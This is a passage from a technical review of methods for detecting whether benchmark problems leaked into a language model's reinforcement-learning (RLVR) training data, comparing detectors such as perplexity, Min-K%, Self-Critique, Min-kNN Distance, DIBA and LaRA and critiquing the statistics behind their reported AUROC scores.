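$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

The standard error is 0.107 for 15 members and 15 non-members, 0.075 for 30 of each, 0.058 for 50 of each, and 0.024 for 300 of each. With 15 of each, the test compares 225 pairs, but these reuse the same 30 items and so contain far less information than 225 independent comparisons would.

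On one AIME set, then, any AUROC between about 0.29 and 0.71 is within two standard errors of guessing. Tao and colleagues ran the AIME tests on three models, and the older detectors always scored between 0.40 and 0.65. These scores are compatible with guessing, but they hardly rule out a useful detector, because one with a true AUROC of 0.71 would still score within two standard errors of guessing about half the time.

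The four-test averages are somewhat more precise, with a standard error of about 0.043 if the tests are independent. Perplexity's average of 0.51 on the Qwen model is therefore compatible with a true average of up to about 0.59. ReCaLL's average of 0.59 is two standard errors above 0.5, but this is weak evidence that its true average exceeds 0.5, because the table contains ten such averages.

A few of the SAT scores differ from 0.5, the AUROC expected from guessing. Min-K%++ has an AUROC of 0.31 on the Qwen model, and perplexity has an AUROC of 0.64 on the DeepSeek model. Tao and colleagues resampled the items 1,000 times to obtain 95% intervals, which run from 0.21 to 0.42 for Min-K%++ and from 0.52 to 0.75 for perplexity. Taken alone, these results contradict the claim that the older detectors are close to guessing.

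However, they did not recur when Zhang, Yue and colleagues trained the same two models again under the RL-MIA recipe. Min-K%++ on SAT then scored 0.52 on the Qwen model instead of 0.31, and perplexity scored 0.44 on the DeepSeek model instead of 0.64. Each change is about two and a half times the standard error of a difference between two independent tests of this size. The published intervals are probably too narrow for a claim about RLVR in general, because they come from resampling the items of one trained model and omit the variation between training runs.

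The most precise matched test in RL-MIA uses GSM8K. Tao and colleagues included 659 of its 1,319 test problems, four times each, in the RLVR data of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.016. This is consistent with guessing and makes a true AUROC above about 0.55 unlikely, at least for that small model and that amount of exposure.

### Higher scores on released models

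Perplexity looks much better in tests on models that other developers trained and released. Zhang, Yue and colleagues sampled 300 members from the RLVR data of each of four such models and compared each sample with the same 300 non-members. In a separate test on Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, they used 100 members and 100 non-members each for mathematics and programming. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tested LIMR, Eurus and Olmo with 30 members and 30 non-members per model. The last column of the table shows how many standard errors perplexity's score is from 0.5.

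| Model | Members / non-members | Perplexity | Min-K% | Distance of perplexity from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 300 / 300 | 0.72 | 0.29 | +9.3 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 300 / 300 | 0.72 | 0.28 | +9.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 300 / 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | +5.5 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 300 / 300 | 0.61 | 0.43 | +4.7 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, mathematics | 100 / 100 | 0.40 | – | −2.4 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, programming | 100 / 100 | 0.36 | – | −3.4 |
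| LIMR | 30 / 30 | 0.73 | 0.26 | +3.1 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 30 / 30 | 0.68 | 0.32 | +2.4 |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 30 / 30 | 0.49 | 0.50 | −0.1 |

Sampling error cannot explain the four results that have 300 items on each side, and it is unlikely to explain the LIMR result. The Eurus result is less certain. The sample is too small to distinguish Eurus from LIMR, and even the gap between Olmo and LIMR is only 2.3 standard errors of the difference.

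Zhang, Yue and colleagues also ran perplexity on the four models that they trained under the RL-MIA recipe. Perplexity averaged 0.53 on these models and 0.67 on the four released models in the first rows of the table. The same team ran both tests, so differences in implementation probably don't explain the gap. The released models may have had more RLVR than the small controlled runs and so may carry a stronger trace, or the members and non-members in the released-model tests may differ in ways unrelated to training.

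### Training problems or easier problems?

In both studies, the non-members come from different sources than the members. Zhang, Yue and colleagues drew the 300 non-members for the four released models from BeyondAIME (100 problems), Omni-MATH (100), MATH-500 (40) and the two AIME sets (60). Most of these are olympiad or hard contest problems, and BeyondAIME is meant to be harder than a school olympiad. Gwak and colleagues restricted their members to olympiad-level problems to reduce the mismatch, but all of their non-members come from AIME 2026.

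A difference in difficulty between members and non-members is enough to produce a high AUROC. Perplexity on a model's own answers mostly measures how certain the model is, and a model tends to be more certain on easy problems. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of members and 30% of non-members are easy, that every easy problem gets a lower perplexity than every hard one, and that membership has no effect on perplexity. If we pair a random member with a random non-member, the member is easy and the non-member is hard in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, and the detector ranks these correctly. In another 42% of pairs, both problems are equally difficult, and the detector ranks half of these correctly. The AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, about what the studies report.

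Gwak and colleagues found some direct evidence of such a mismatch. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model of Eurus and LIMR, five attempts at each problem. It solved 8 of the 30 members and 1 of the 30 non-members for Eurus, and 6 of the 30 members and none of the non-members for LIMR. They also measured the log-probability of the correct final answer given the problem. In the base model, this averaged 0.37 nats per token higher for LIMR's members than for non-members. The gap was 0.44 nats in LIMR itself, so most of it existed before RLVR.

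Difficulty may not be the only reason. AIME 2026 is newer than the base model, but the members are public problems that could have been in its pretraining data. Perplexity might therefore be detecting contamination from pretraining.

Gwak and colleagues then continued RLVR on LIMR and Eurus for two more passes, using the 30 members and 970 other olympiad problems. Perplexity's AUROC barely changed, though it should have risen if perplexity were measuring exposure during RLVR. On LIMR it went from 0.73 to 0.74 and stayed there, and on Eurus it went from 0.68 to 0.69 and then 0.67. The models had already trained on these members, so the trace could have reached its maximum earlier, but a difference between the member and non-member problems explains the flat scores more simply.

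Three further results from Zhang, Yue and colleagues are hard to square with a trace of RLVR exposure:

- On the Nemotron model, perplexity scored below 0.5 in both subjects. A membership signal should not change direction from one model to the next. Difficulty does not obviously explain this either, because the mathematics non-members came from BeyondAIME and should have been the harder group. Other differences between the sources may matter more there.
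- Perplexity scored 0.70 on OpenR1-Distill-7B, which went through SFT on another model's written reasoning. SFT should leave a stronger trace, yet the score is no higher than on the best RLVR models.
- When the researchers had GPT-4o reword the members of DAPO-Qwen-32B, the AUROC went from 0.63 to 0.66. Rewording should weaken a trace tied to the exact problem text, though a trace in how the model solves the problem could survive it.

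Test sets for pretraining data, such as WikiMIA, have the same weakness. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) traced some apparent successes of detectors to differences in date between texts in the training data and texts outside it. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) proposed checking test sets by training a classifier to separate the two groups without querying the model. These blind classifiers did better than the leading detectors on eight published test sets. If a blind classifier can do better than the detectors on a test set, a high AUROC there is not evidence that a detector has found a trace of the training data in the model.

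For RLVR, this check would mean training a classifier on the problem texts alone, as *OLMo-Detect* did for GSM8K. Testing perplexity on the base model with the same 300 members and 300 non-members would be just as informative. If perplexity already scored about 0.72 on the base model, RLVR could not be the reason for that score. Neither Zhang, Yue and colleagues nor Gwak and colleagues report such a test for perplexity. Gwak and colleagues added a test on Knights and Knaves and SAT in which members and non-members come from the same source, but it covers only Self-Critique (Tao and colleagues' detector) and their own method.

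### Why perplexity and Min-K% mirror each other

For the released models, the AUROCs of perplexity and Min-K% add up to almost exactly 1: 0.72 and 0.28 for SimpleRL, 0.73 and 0.26 for LIMR, and 0.68 and 0.32 for Eurus. Many of the RL-MIA scores do too, including 0.56 and 0.44 on AIME 2025, but some don't, such as 0.41 and 0.40 for the DeepSeek model on AIME 2025.

Loss and Min-K% both use the same token probabilities, so the two detectors should agree, and on a reasoning model's own answers they should agree closely. Suppose that 80% of the tokens in an answer have an average loss of 0.01 and the other 20% have an average loss of 1. The loss of the whole answer is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208, and the least likely fifth of the tokens contributes 96% of it. Min-K% with k = 20 averages that same fifth, so the two detectors would rank problems in nearly the same order and have nearly the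 same AUROC.

A reversed sign would explain the pattern, because reversing a score turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$. Likely text has low perplexity but high Min-K%, if Min-K% is computed as an average log-probability. Some programs store Min-K% as a negative average, which makes it low for likely text, like perplexity. If a program reverses only one score when both need it, or reverses one twice, the results are mirrored around 0.5.

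The papers describe what each detector assumes but do not state the sign they used to compute each AUROC. Perplexity more likely has the intended sign. In a further analysis of GSM8K, Tao and colleagues treat the problems with the lowest perplexity scores as the least contaminated, which makes sense only if a high score means low perplexity. The base model's success on members also suggests that members should have lower perplexity. If so, Min-K% identifies members about as well as perplexity does, and its 0.28 on SimpleRL should be 0.72. If perplexity has the wrong sign instead, members have the less probable answers, and neither detector works as its designers intended.

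The published rankings understate how similar Min-K% and perplexity are. Min-K% comes last in the comparison by Zhang, Yue and colleagues, with an average of 0.42 over eight models. If its scores were read in the opposite direction, its average would be 0.58, close to perplexity's 0.60. Min-K% would still not be a good detector of RLVR exposure, because it would then have the same problem as perplexity with the choice of non-members.

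An AUROC far below 0.5 is informative, but an auditor can use it only if they know in advance whether members should score higher or lower than non-members. Choosing the better direction after looking at the labels makes noise look useful. With 15 members and 15 non-members, a worthless detector would score 0.59 on average this way, and with 30 of each it would score 0.56. For Min-K%, the theory fixes the direction, so reversing the scores is legitimate. For Min-K%++, the direction is less clear. As Gwak and colleagues continued training on the members, its AUROC on Eurus fell from 0.29 to 0.26 and then 0.20, which could mean that the training left a growing trace with the sign reversed. On LIMR, though, it went from 0.60 to 0.58 and then 0.63. An auditor with only the finished model would not know which direction to expect.

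### How large could a real signal be?

The tests on generated puzzles avoid most of the problems with difficulty and source. Tao and colleagues and Zhang, Yue and colleagues together report perplexity scores that average 0.50 across eight RLVR runs on Knights and Knaves and 0.53 across five on SAT. The runs probably share many puzzles, so these averages are less precise than averages from thirteen independent tests would be, but they still make a strong and general signal unlikely.

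Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may gain as much confidence on similar unseen puzzles as on leaked ones, so matched tests may be too strict in one respect. Jebreel and colleagues cite work showing that membership detectors often mistake non-members for members when the two are similar in meaning. But to claim that a particular test item leaked, an auditor still has to distinguish it from similar unseen items, so the low scores are the relevant ones.

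Even at its upper end, an AUROC of 0.55, the GSM8K result would be of limited use. That AUROC corresponds to a separation of 0.18 standard deviations between members and non-members. By the approximation of Shihab and colleagues, an audit of a whole benchmark would then need about 780 items to detect a leak of half of them, and about 4,900 at the measured AUROC of 0.52. Scores were higher on released models, but at a false-positive rate of at most 5%, perplexity flagged only 4 of LIMR's 30 members and 7 of Eurus's 30.

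An auditor who has the checkpoint from just before RLVR can correct for difficulty by subtracting that model's score on each problem. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested likelihood-based detectors with this correction, as well as versions that score the model's own answers. A detector that compares how the two checkpoints behave over many sampled answers beat all of them, with an AUROC of about 0.8. It was less accurate on problems the base model already solved consistently, since RLVR had little left to change there.

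## What traces of a training problem does RLVR leave?

RLVR rewards whole answers, so researchers have also looked for traces of training in how a model solves a problem. They have built detectors around four possible traces. After training on a problem, a model may struggle to produce a second solution, or its sampled answers may resemble one another. It may also behave differently from an earlier checkpoint, and its internal representations may change in unusual ways when someone alters the problem.

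| Detector | What it compares | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | Token entropy in a first answer and in a requested alternative | Probabilities of the most likely tokens |
| Min-kNN Distance | The wording of 32 sampled answers | Sampled text only |
| DIBA | Behaviour before and after RLVR | Both checkpoints, token probabilities, an answer checker and labelled examples |
| LaRA | Internal representations of a problem and of altered versions | The model's internal states and some clean problems |

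### Self-Critique: asking for a different solution

Tao and colleagues expect a model to keep to a solution that RLVR has rewarded, even when a user asks for another. Their detector, Self-Critique, works as follows:

1. The model answers the problem, choosing the most probable token at every step. The auditor records the token entropy at each position as a sequence $E_1$.
2. The auditor shows the model the problem and its first answer, and asks for a different line of reasoning or an alternative solution.
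3. The model answers again in the same way, which gives a second sequence, $E_2$.
4. The auditor computes how similar the two sequences are. A high similarity suggests that the problem was in the RLVR data.

The score is

$$s = \frac{E_1 \cdot E_2}{\|E_1\|\,\|E_2\|} \times \frac{\min(|E_1|, |E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|, |E_2|)}$$

The first factor is the cosine similarity, computed after adding zeros to the end of the shorter sequence. The second factor lowers the score when the answers differ in length. Suppose $E_1$ = (0.1, 1.0, 0.0, 0.8) and $E_2$ = (0.1, 0.9, 0.1). The cosine similarity is 0.91 / (1.285 × 0.911) = 0.78, and the length factor is 3/4, so the score is 0.58.

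The formula compares the sequences position by position, so it is sensitive to small shifts. If the model repeated its first answer exactly but added one word at the start, every entropy peak would move by one position. If high and near-zero entropies alternated, the cosine could drop from 1 to almost 0 even though the reasoning was the same.

The auditor needs to show the model its first answer, because detection fell to about chance when Tao and colleagues only asked for an unusual technique. The wording of the request matters less. Across six versions, AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.76 on AIME 2025 and from 0.63 to 0.70 on Knights and Knaves. The auditor also doesn't need the whole vocabulary, since using only the three most likely tokens lowered AUROC on AIME 2025 from 0.716 to 0.702.

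On RL-MIA, Self-Critique had the following AUROCs:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves | SAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 0.76 | 0.72 | – | – | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | – | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The averages for the first two models are more than three standard errors above 0.5, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Self-Critique was not always the best method. On SAT, a simpler entropy-based method that puts unrelated text in front of the problem scored 0.77 with the Qwen model but 0.45 with the DeepSeek model.

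### Exposure in both pretraining and RLVR

Public benchmarks may have leaked into pretraining as well as into the RLVR data. Tao and colleagues tested this combination on the half-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained on part of GSM8K. They ranked all 1,319 test problems by perplexity, which they used as a sign of pretraining exposure. They then ran Self-Critique on smaller and smaller subsets of the problems with the weakest sign of exposure, and on random subsets of the same size.

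| Share of problems kept | Approximate number | AUROC, weakest pretraining signal | AUROC, random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,319 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 1,055 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 791 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 396 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 132 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

With 132 problems, the standard error is about 0.05, so the rise to 0.88 is real for this model. Tao and colleagues conclude that exposure in pretraining hides the trace of RLVR. But perplexity also depends on difficulty, so the problems they kept are probably the harder ones. RLVR has more to change on harder problems, so the trace could be stronger there even if none of GSM8K had leaked into pretraining. Either way, the high score applies to only a tenth of the benchmark.

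### Min-kNN Distance: looking for near-copies

Zhang, Yue and colleagues developed Min-kNN Distance from their finding that a model settles on fewer ways of solving the problems it trained on. The auditor samples $m$ answers, $o_1, \dots, o_m$, to the same problem. For each pair, the auditor counts the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, as in CDD, and divides by the length of the longer one. This gives the distance $d(o_i, o_j)$. Each answer then gets the distance to its nearest neighbour,

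$$\mathrm{NN}_i = \min_{j \neq i} d(o_i, o_j)$$

and the score is the average of the $k$ smallest of these distances. Zhang, Yue and colleagues use 32 answers and $k = 10$. A low score suggests that the problem was in the RLVR data.

Take the earlier question of how many positive whole numbers below 100 are multiples of 7, and suppose that a model gives four answers of seven tokens each:

- A: 7 × 14 = 98 so 14
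- B: 7 × 14 = 98 thus 14
- C: 14 × 7 = 98 so 14
- D: 100 / 7 = 14.3 so 14

A and B differ in one token out of seven, so their distance is 1/7, or about 0.14. The other distances are calculated the same way.

| | A | B | C | D | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.14 | – | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.43 | – | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.43 | – | 0.43 |

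With $k = 2$, the score is (0.14 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.14, whereas the average distance over all six pairs is 0.43. The score is low when some of the answers are nearly identical, even if others use a different method, so it can detect a model that has kept two or three solutions to a problem. CDD, which measures distances from a single greedy answer, can miss such a model because many samples may follow another solution. In the tests by Zhang, Yue and colleagues, CDD averaged 0.47 and Min-kNN Distance 0.70.

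| Model | Min-kNN Distance | Self-Critique |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-Math, Knights and Knaves | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-Math, SAT | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAT | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.51 |

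The last four models matter most because their members and non-members are puzzles of the same kind. Min-kNN Distance averages 0.68 on them and 0.72 on the four released models, whose non-members come from different sources than their members. Perplexity drops much more, from 0.67 on the released models to 0.53 on the last four. Differences between sources therefore explain little of Min-kNN Distance's success, although its score of 0.57 on SAT is consistent with guessing.

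Further tests on other models are harder to interpret:

- **Reworded problems.** When GPT-4o paraphrased the training problems of DAPO-Qwen-32B, AUROC barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.71. The signal does not depend on exact wording. But paraphrasing also preserves a problem's difficulty, so this test cannot rule out a difference in difficulty between members and non-members.
- **Distilled models.** Min-kNN Distance identified the SFT problems of OpenR1-Distill-7B, which learned from another model's reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.76. Zhang, Yue and colleagues suggest that the student inherits its teacher's narrow range of solutions. SFT might also produce similar answers by itself, so a low distance doesn't show that a problem entered through RLVR.
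- **Code.** On the Nemotron model, the AUROC was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.69 for programming. Programs that solve the same task may vary more in form, which would make repetition harder to detect.

Min-kNN Distance needs only a model's text output, so an auditor can use it on a model whose commercial interface hides token probabilities. In one test it took 6.65 seconds per problem, compared with 2.22 for Self-Critique. Zhang, Yue and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so the score covers only the beginning of each answer for reasoning models that write much more. Answers to an easy problem may also be similar even if the model never trained on it, and the method has no earlier checkpoint to compare against.

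### DIBA: comparing two checkpoints

Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA), by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, uses the checkpoint from just before RLVR or a close equivalent. The auditor samples eight answers to a problem from each model and computes the share of correct answers before and after. The auditor also measures how much more probable the finished model's answers have become:

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log \pi_{\text{after}}(o_i \mid q) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(o_i \mid q)\big]$$

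Here $o_1, \dots, o_N$ are answers from the finished model. DIBA includes a second version of this measure that divides by the compressed size of each answer, so that repetitive text counts for less. A third measure averages $r - \log r - 1$ over the tokens, where $r$ is a token's probability before RLVR divided by its probability after. If a token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, $r$ is 0.625 and the result is 0.095. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the result is 0.130. The result is never negative, so changes in opposite directions do not cancel out in the average. A classifier trained on known members and non-members combines these values into one score.

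Likelihood is more useful here because comparing the two models removes much of the effect of difficulty. Suppose a model's answers to an easy non-member have a loss of 0.20 under the earlier checkpoint and 0.18 under the finished model. For a hard member, the losses are 0.60 and 0.45. The easy problem looks like the member if the auditor uses only the finished model's loss, but the drops in loss, 0.02 and 0.15, rank the two correctly. The comparison also needs no reference solution, because the finished model generates the text. If the auditor samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, $\Delta$ estimates the KL divergence from the earlier section with the two models swapped. It measures how far RLVR has moved the model on that problem.

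This correction is incomplete, because RLVR also changes a model's answers to problems outside the training data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57 when they used only the corrected loss on the model's own answers. The best likelihood-based or entropy-based alternative reached 0.645.

DIBA did considerably better. The table gives its AUROC on competition mathematics problems for two Qwen models, first for all problems, then separately for those the model solved on every attempt and those it solved on none.

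| Model and algorithm | All problems | Both models always correct | Both models always wrong | Remaining problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 0.713 | 0.551 | 0.687 | 0.765 |
| 3B, DAPO | 0.835 | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.912 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.749 | 0.525 | 0.661 | 0.877 |
| 7B, DAPO | 0.819 | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.937 |

DIBA performs close to chance on problems that both models always solve, as expected, since these problems produce no reward gradient. In the 7B GRPO test, 191 of the 508 problems were in this group. DIBA also tends to flag easy non-members that the model solves more reliably after RLVR because it has improved in general.

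Most of DIBA's strength seems to come from measuring the gain in correctness, while the change in likelihood adds a smaller amount. For the 3B model trained with DAPO, the full method found 15.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It still found 11.4% without the three probability-based measures, but none when it used only the finished model's share of correct answers.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained unusually intensively, running RLVR for 60 passes over the data with 16 rollouts per problem in each pass. Detection was near chance early in training and improved as the gap widened between accuracy on training problems and accuracy on other problems. An AUROC of about 0.8 may therefore overstate how well detection would work on a model trained on each problem only a few times.

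DIBA's need for labelled examples is another obstacle. In the main tests, its classifier learned from problems drawn from the same source as the suspect training data. A classifier trained on one model size often worked on the other, but switching between GRPO and DAPO reduced its performance much more than switching sizes did. One likely reason is that the signal can change direction. In three of the four models, the members that DIBA identified most clearly had large shifts in probability, but in the 3B DAPO model they had unusually small ones. An auditor who does not know the training recipe might have no suitable examples to show the classifier which direction to expect.

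A developer could also hide the evidence from an auditor who can see only text. When another language model reworded the answers without changing their final results, DIBA's AUROC on the 3B DAPO model fell from 0.83 to 0.67. Min-kNN Distance depends directly on wording, so rewording may weaken it too.

### LaRA: altering the problem

Layer-wise Representation Analysis (LaRA), by Gwak and colleagues, examines how the model represents the problem, without using its answers. RLVR updates the weights that process the problem, so the representations could contain a trace even where likelihoods don't.

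The auditor first has another language model write several questions similar to the original, then replaces an important piece of information in each question with a blank. The suspect model processes all versions, and the auditor averages its representations over the tokens of each question, separately for every layer. LaRA computes three measures from these averages:

- **Representation shift magnitude** is the distance that blanking moves the original question's representation, relative to the similar questions. If the original moves by 13 units and three similar questions move by 8, 10 and 12, the mean of the three is 10 and their standard deviation is 2, so the score is (13 − 10) / 2 = 1.5.
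- **Directional collapse** is the cosine similarity between the original question's shift and the average shift of the similar questions.
- **The representation stability index** measures how widely paraphrases of the blanked question scatter, again relative to the similar questions. Despite the name, a high value means more scatter.

Gwak and colleagues expect a training problem to have a larger shift, stronger alignment with the common direction and less scatter. They standardise each measure against problems known to be clean, reverse the sign of the scatter measure, and average over all measures and layers.

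On the released models, LaRA's AUROC was 0.80 for LIMR, 0.63 for Eurus and 0.54 for Olmo. Each test used 30 members and 30 non-members, so only the LIMR score is clearly above 0.5. The members and non-members came from different sources, which could have contributed to that score.

Gwak and colleagues removed that difference in a second experiment. They continued training LIMR and Eurus, then tested them on Knights and Knaves and SAT, where members and non-members come from the same source. LaRA scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on LIMR and between 0.62 and 0.72 on Eurus. This is the best evidence for LaRA, because the LIMR result held up in a fairer comparison.

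Gwak and colleagues' separate analysis of LIMR raises doubts about how the score works. Members had lower directional collapse than clean problems, and more scatter in the middle and late layers. The combined score assumes the opposite in both cases, so it is unclear how it could reach 0.80. The published detection rates also fit a test with 26 members better than one with 30, which suggests that LaRA did not score every problem. On Eurus, the AUROC was 0.62 with one blank, 0.77 with three and 0.69 with four, though such differences are within sampling error.

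Dai and colleagues found almost no membership signal inside their RLVR model. This is compatible with LaRA's result because they measured how well representations predicted the reference solution, while LaRA measures how representations of the question respond to a change.

### Why do results for Self-Critique disagree?

Self-Critique has the widest range of published results, from well above chance to slightly below it.

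| Study | Test | Self-Critique AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen and DeepSeek models, Knights and Knaves and SAT | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| Zhang, Yue and colleagues | The same models and puzzles, trained again | 0.43 to 0.54 |
| Zhang, Yue and colleagues | Four released models | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| Zhang, Yue and colleagues | Nemotron, mathematics and programming | 0.75 and 0.47 |
| Gwak and colleagues | Eurus, LIMR and Olmo | 0.70, 0.44 and 0.42 |
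| Gwak and colleagues | Eurus, Knights and Knaves and SAT | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| Gwak and colleagues | LIMR, Knights and Knaves and SAT | 0.46 to 0.53 |

The first two rows allow the closest comparison. Across the four combinations of model and puzzle, Self-Critique averages 0.66 in the first study and 0.50 in the second. The gap is about four standard errors, so the choice of test items is very unlikely to explain it.

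The teams' results might differ because they ran the detector differently. Tao and colleagues found that Self-Critique worked best when both answers used the most probable token at every step. Zhang, Yue and colleagues say their experiments used random sampling and a 1,024-token limit by default, but also that their baselines follow the original method, so it is unclear which settings they used for Self-Critique. If the limit did apply, two long answers of different lengths would both stop at 1,024 tokens, making the length factor 1 and removing useful information.

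Another possible cause is variation between training runs, since two runs with the same recipe can differ in how strongly the model comes to prefer one solution. The model may also matter, since Gwak and colleagues obtained better results on Eurus than on LIMR with the same puzzles. But their scores also vary for a single checkpoint. After one further pass of training on Eurus, Self-Critique has an AUROC of 0.58 in their main results and 0.68 in a table of confidence intervals. After two passes, the figures are 0.78 and 0.70.

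The evidence suggests that the detector works on some models and fails on others, with no known way to tell in advance which will happen. Combining it with LaRA does not solve this. A fixed mixture of the two raised the AUROC on Eurus to 0.73, but on LIMR it scored 0.47, far below LaRA alone.

### An independent test after a large training run

In each of these studies, the researchers found their own method the best overall. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei compared detectors but included none of their own. After SFT and preference training, they trained an OLMo 3 model by reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. For each of four tasks, they had set aside 250 random problems as non-members and drew 250 members from the rest. Classifiers that used only the text of the problems averaged 0.52, so the two groups were well matched.

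| Detector | Mathematics | Programming | Instruction following | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-kNN Distance | 0.571 | 0.497 | 0.469 | 0.495 |
| Self-Critique | 0.524 | 0.496 | 0.495 | 0.492 |
| Perplexity of the model's answer | 0.536 | 0.499 | 0.459 | 0.501 |
| Perplexity of the input text | 0.560 | 0.487 | 0.516 | 0.456 |

The standard error is about 0.026, so Min-kNN Distance on mathematics is 2.7 standard errors above 0.5. Earlier work also suggests that a signal would appear in mathematics. But the study includes twelve detectors and four tasks, so one result this large could arise by chance. Perplexity of the input text did almost as well. Even if the effect is real, it is much smaller than the average of 0.70 that Zhang, Yue and colleagues found.

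The amount of exposure may explain the difference. Zhang, Liu and Wei designed their training to resemble commercial practice, where a model makes only one or a few passes over a large, varied dataset. Each problem has less influence in such a run than in one that makes three passes over a pool of 1,000 puzzles. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this remains a hypothesis. A direct test would vary the number of passes and the pool size while keeping the model and the test problems the same.

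The comparison leaves out DIBA and LaRA. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues) includes a set of 290 members and 290 non-members for RLVR, but some of these are GSM8K problems, on which a detector could pick up traces of mid-training rather than RLVR. *Leaky Students* (2026) uses DIBA as a baseline, but for on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's judgement of the student's own answers. This training signal differs from a pass/fail reward, so the results would not establish how well DIBA works for RLVR.

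### How often do the detectors raise a false alarm?

Neither Tao and colleagues nor Zhang, Yue and colleagues report how many members their own methods find at the low false-positive rates that an accusation requires. The available figures use different limits:

| Detector | Model | False-positive rate allowed | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIBA | Qwen 3B and 7B, GRPO | 0.1% | 7% and 8% |
| DIBA | Qwen 3B and 7B, DAPO | 0.1% | 15% and 11% |
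| LaRA | LIMR | 5% | 46% |
| LaRA | Eurus | 5% | 19% |
| LaRA | Olmo | 5% | 4% |
| Self-Critique | LIMR | 5% | 0% |
| Self-Critique | Eurus | 5% | 27% |
| Self-Critique | Olmo | 5% | 3% |

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 problems leaked. A detector with LaRA's rates on LIMR would flag 46 leaked problems and 45 others, a precision of 51%. With LaRA's rates on Eurus, the precision would be 30%. DIBA, at a detection rate of 10%, would flag 10 leaked problems and about one other, a precision of about 92%.

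DIBA's false-positive rate is less certain than the 0.1% figure implies. Its test used 508 problems in all, so a limit of 0.1% allows no false alarms. If about 250 of those were non-members, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. At a rate of 1%, DIBA would wrongly flag nine problems in the example, and its precision would fall to 53%.

LaRA's rates are even less certain because, with 30 non-members, the 5% limit allows only one false alarm. Gwak and colleagues report a detection rate of 23% for LaRA combined with Self-Critique on Eurus after two more passes, with a 95% interval from 0% to 92%.

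Shihab and colleagues' approximation implies that, in an audit of a whole benchmark, a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 would need about 45 problems to detect a leak of half of them. With an AUROC of 0.571, which Min-kNN Distance reached on mathematics in *WildTrace*, it would need about 390.

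## How much can exposure during RLVR inflate a test score, and how can that be checked?

The harm done by test problems in the RLVR data depends on how much they raise the test score, whether or not a detector finds them. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by training two models with clean SFT and then GRPO, with and without half of each of six benchmarks in the GRPO data. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.53% on the benchmarks without the leak and 39.72% with it, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.37% without it and 37.59% with it. They conclude that leaking test problems during a short GRPO run made no significant difference.

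Most of the Llama model's 2.22-point rise comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which together have only 60 problems. On the three largest benchmarks, the leak changed the two models' scores by −2.5 to +3.4 points, with no consistent direction. GRPO without the leak added only 2.12 points to each model's average, so these runs taught the models little overall.

The averages also dilute the effect, because only half of each benchmark leaked. If a share $f$ of the problems leaked, and training on them raised accuracy by $g$ points more than on comparable problems outside the training data, the score is inflated by $f \cdot g$ points. In the MATH-500 test by Dai and colleagues, the accuracy gap between members and non-members widened by 7.3 points. If half of a benchmark had leaked, an increase of that size would inflate its score by about 3.7 points, which a comparison of two single runs could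 easily miss.

### Longer training on fewer problems

The effect on the training problems is clearer in longer runs. In the 20-pass run by Chen and colleagues, accuracy kept rising on the training problems after it levelled off on validation problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run of about 13 passes in which a model learned to write programs with machine-checked proofs. The average reward was lower on validation problems than on training problems, although the two sets may also have differed in difficulty.

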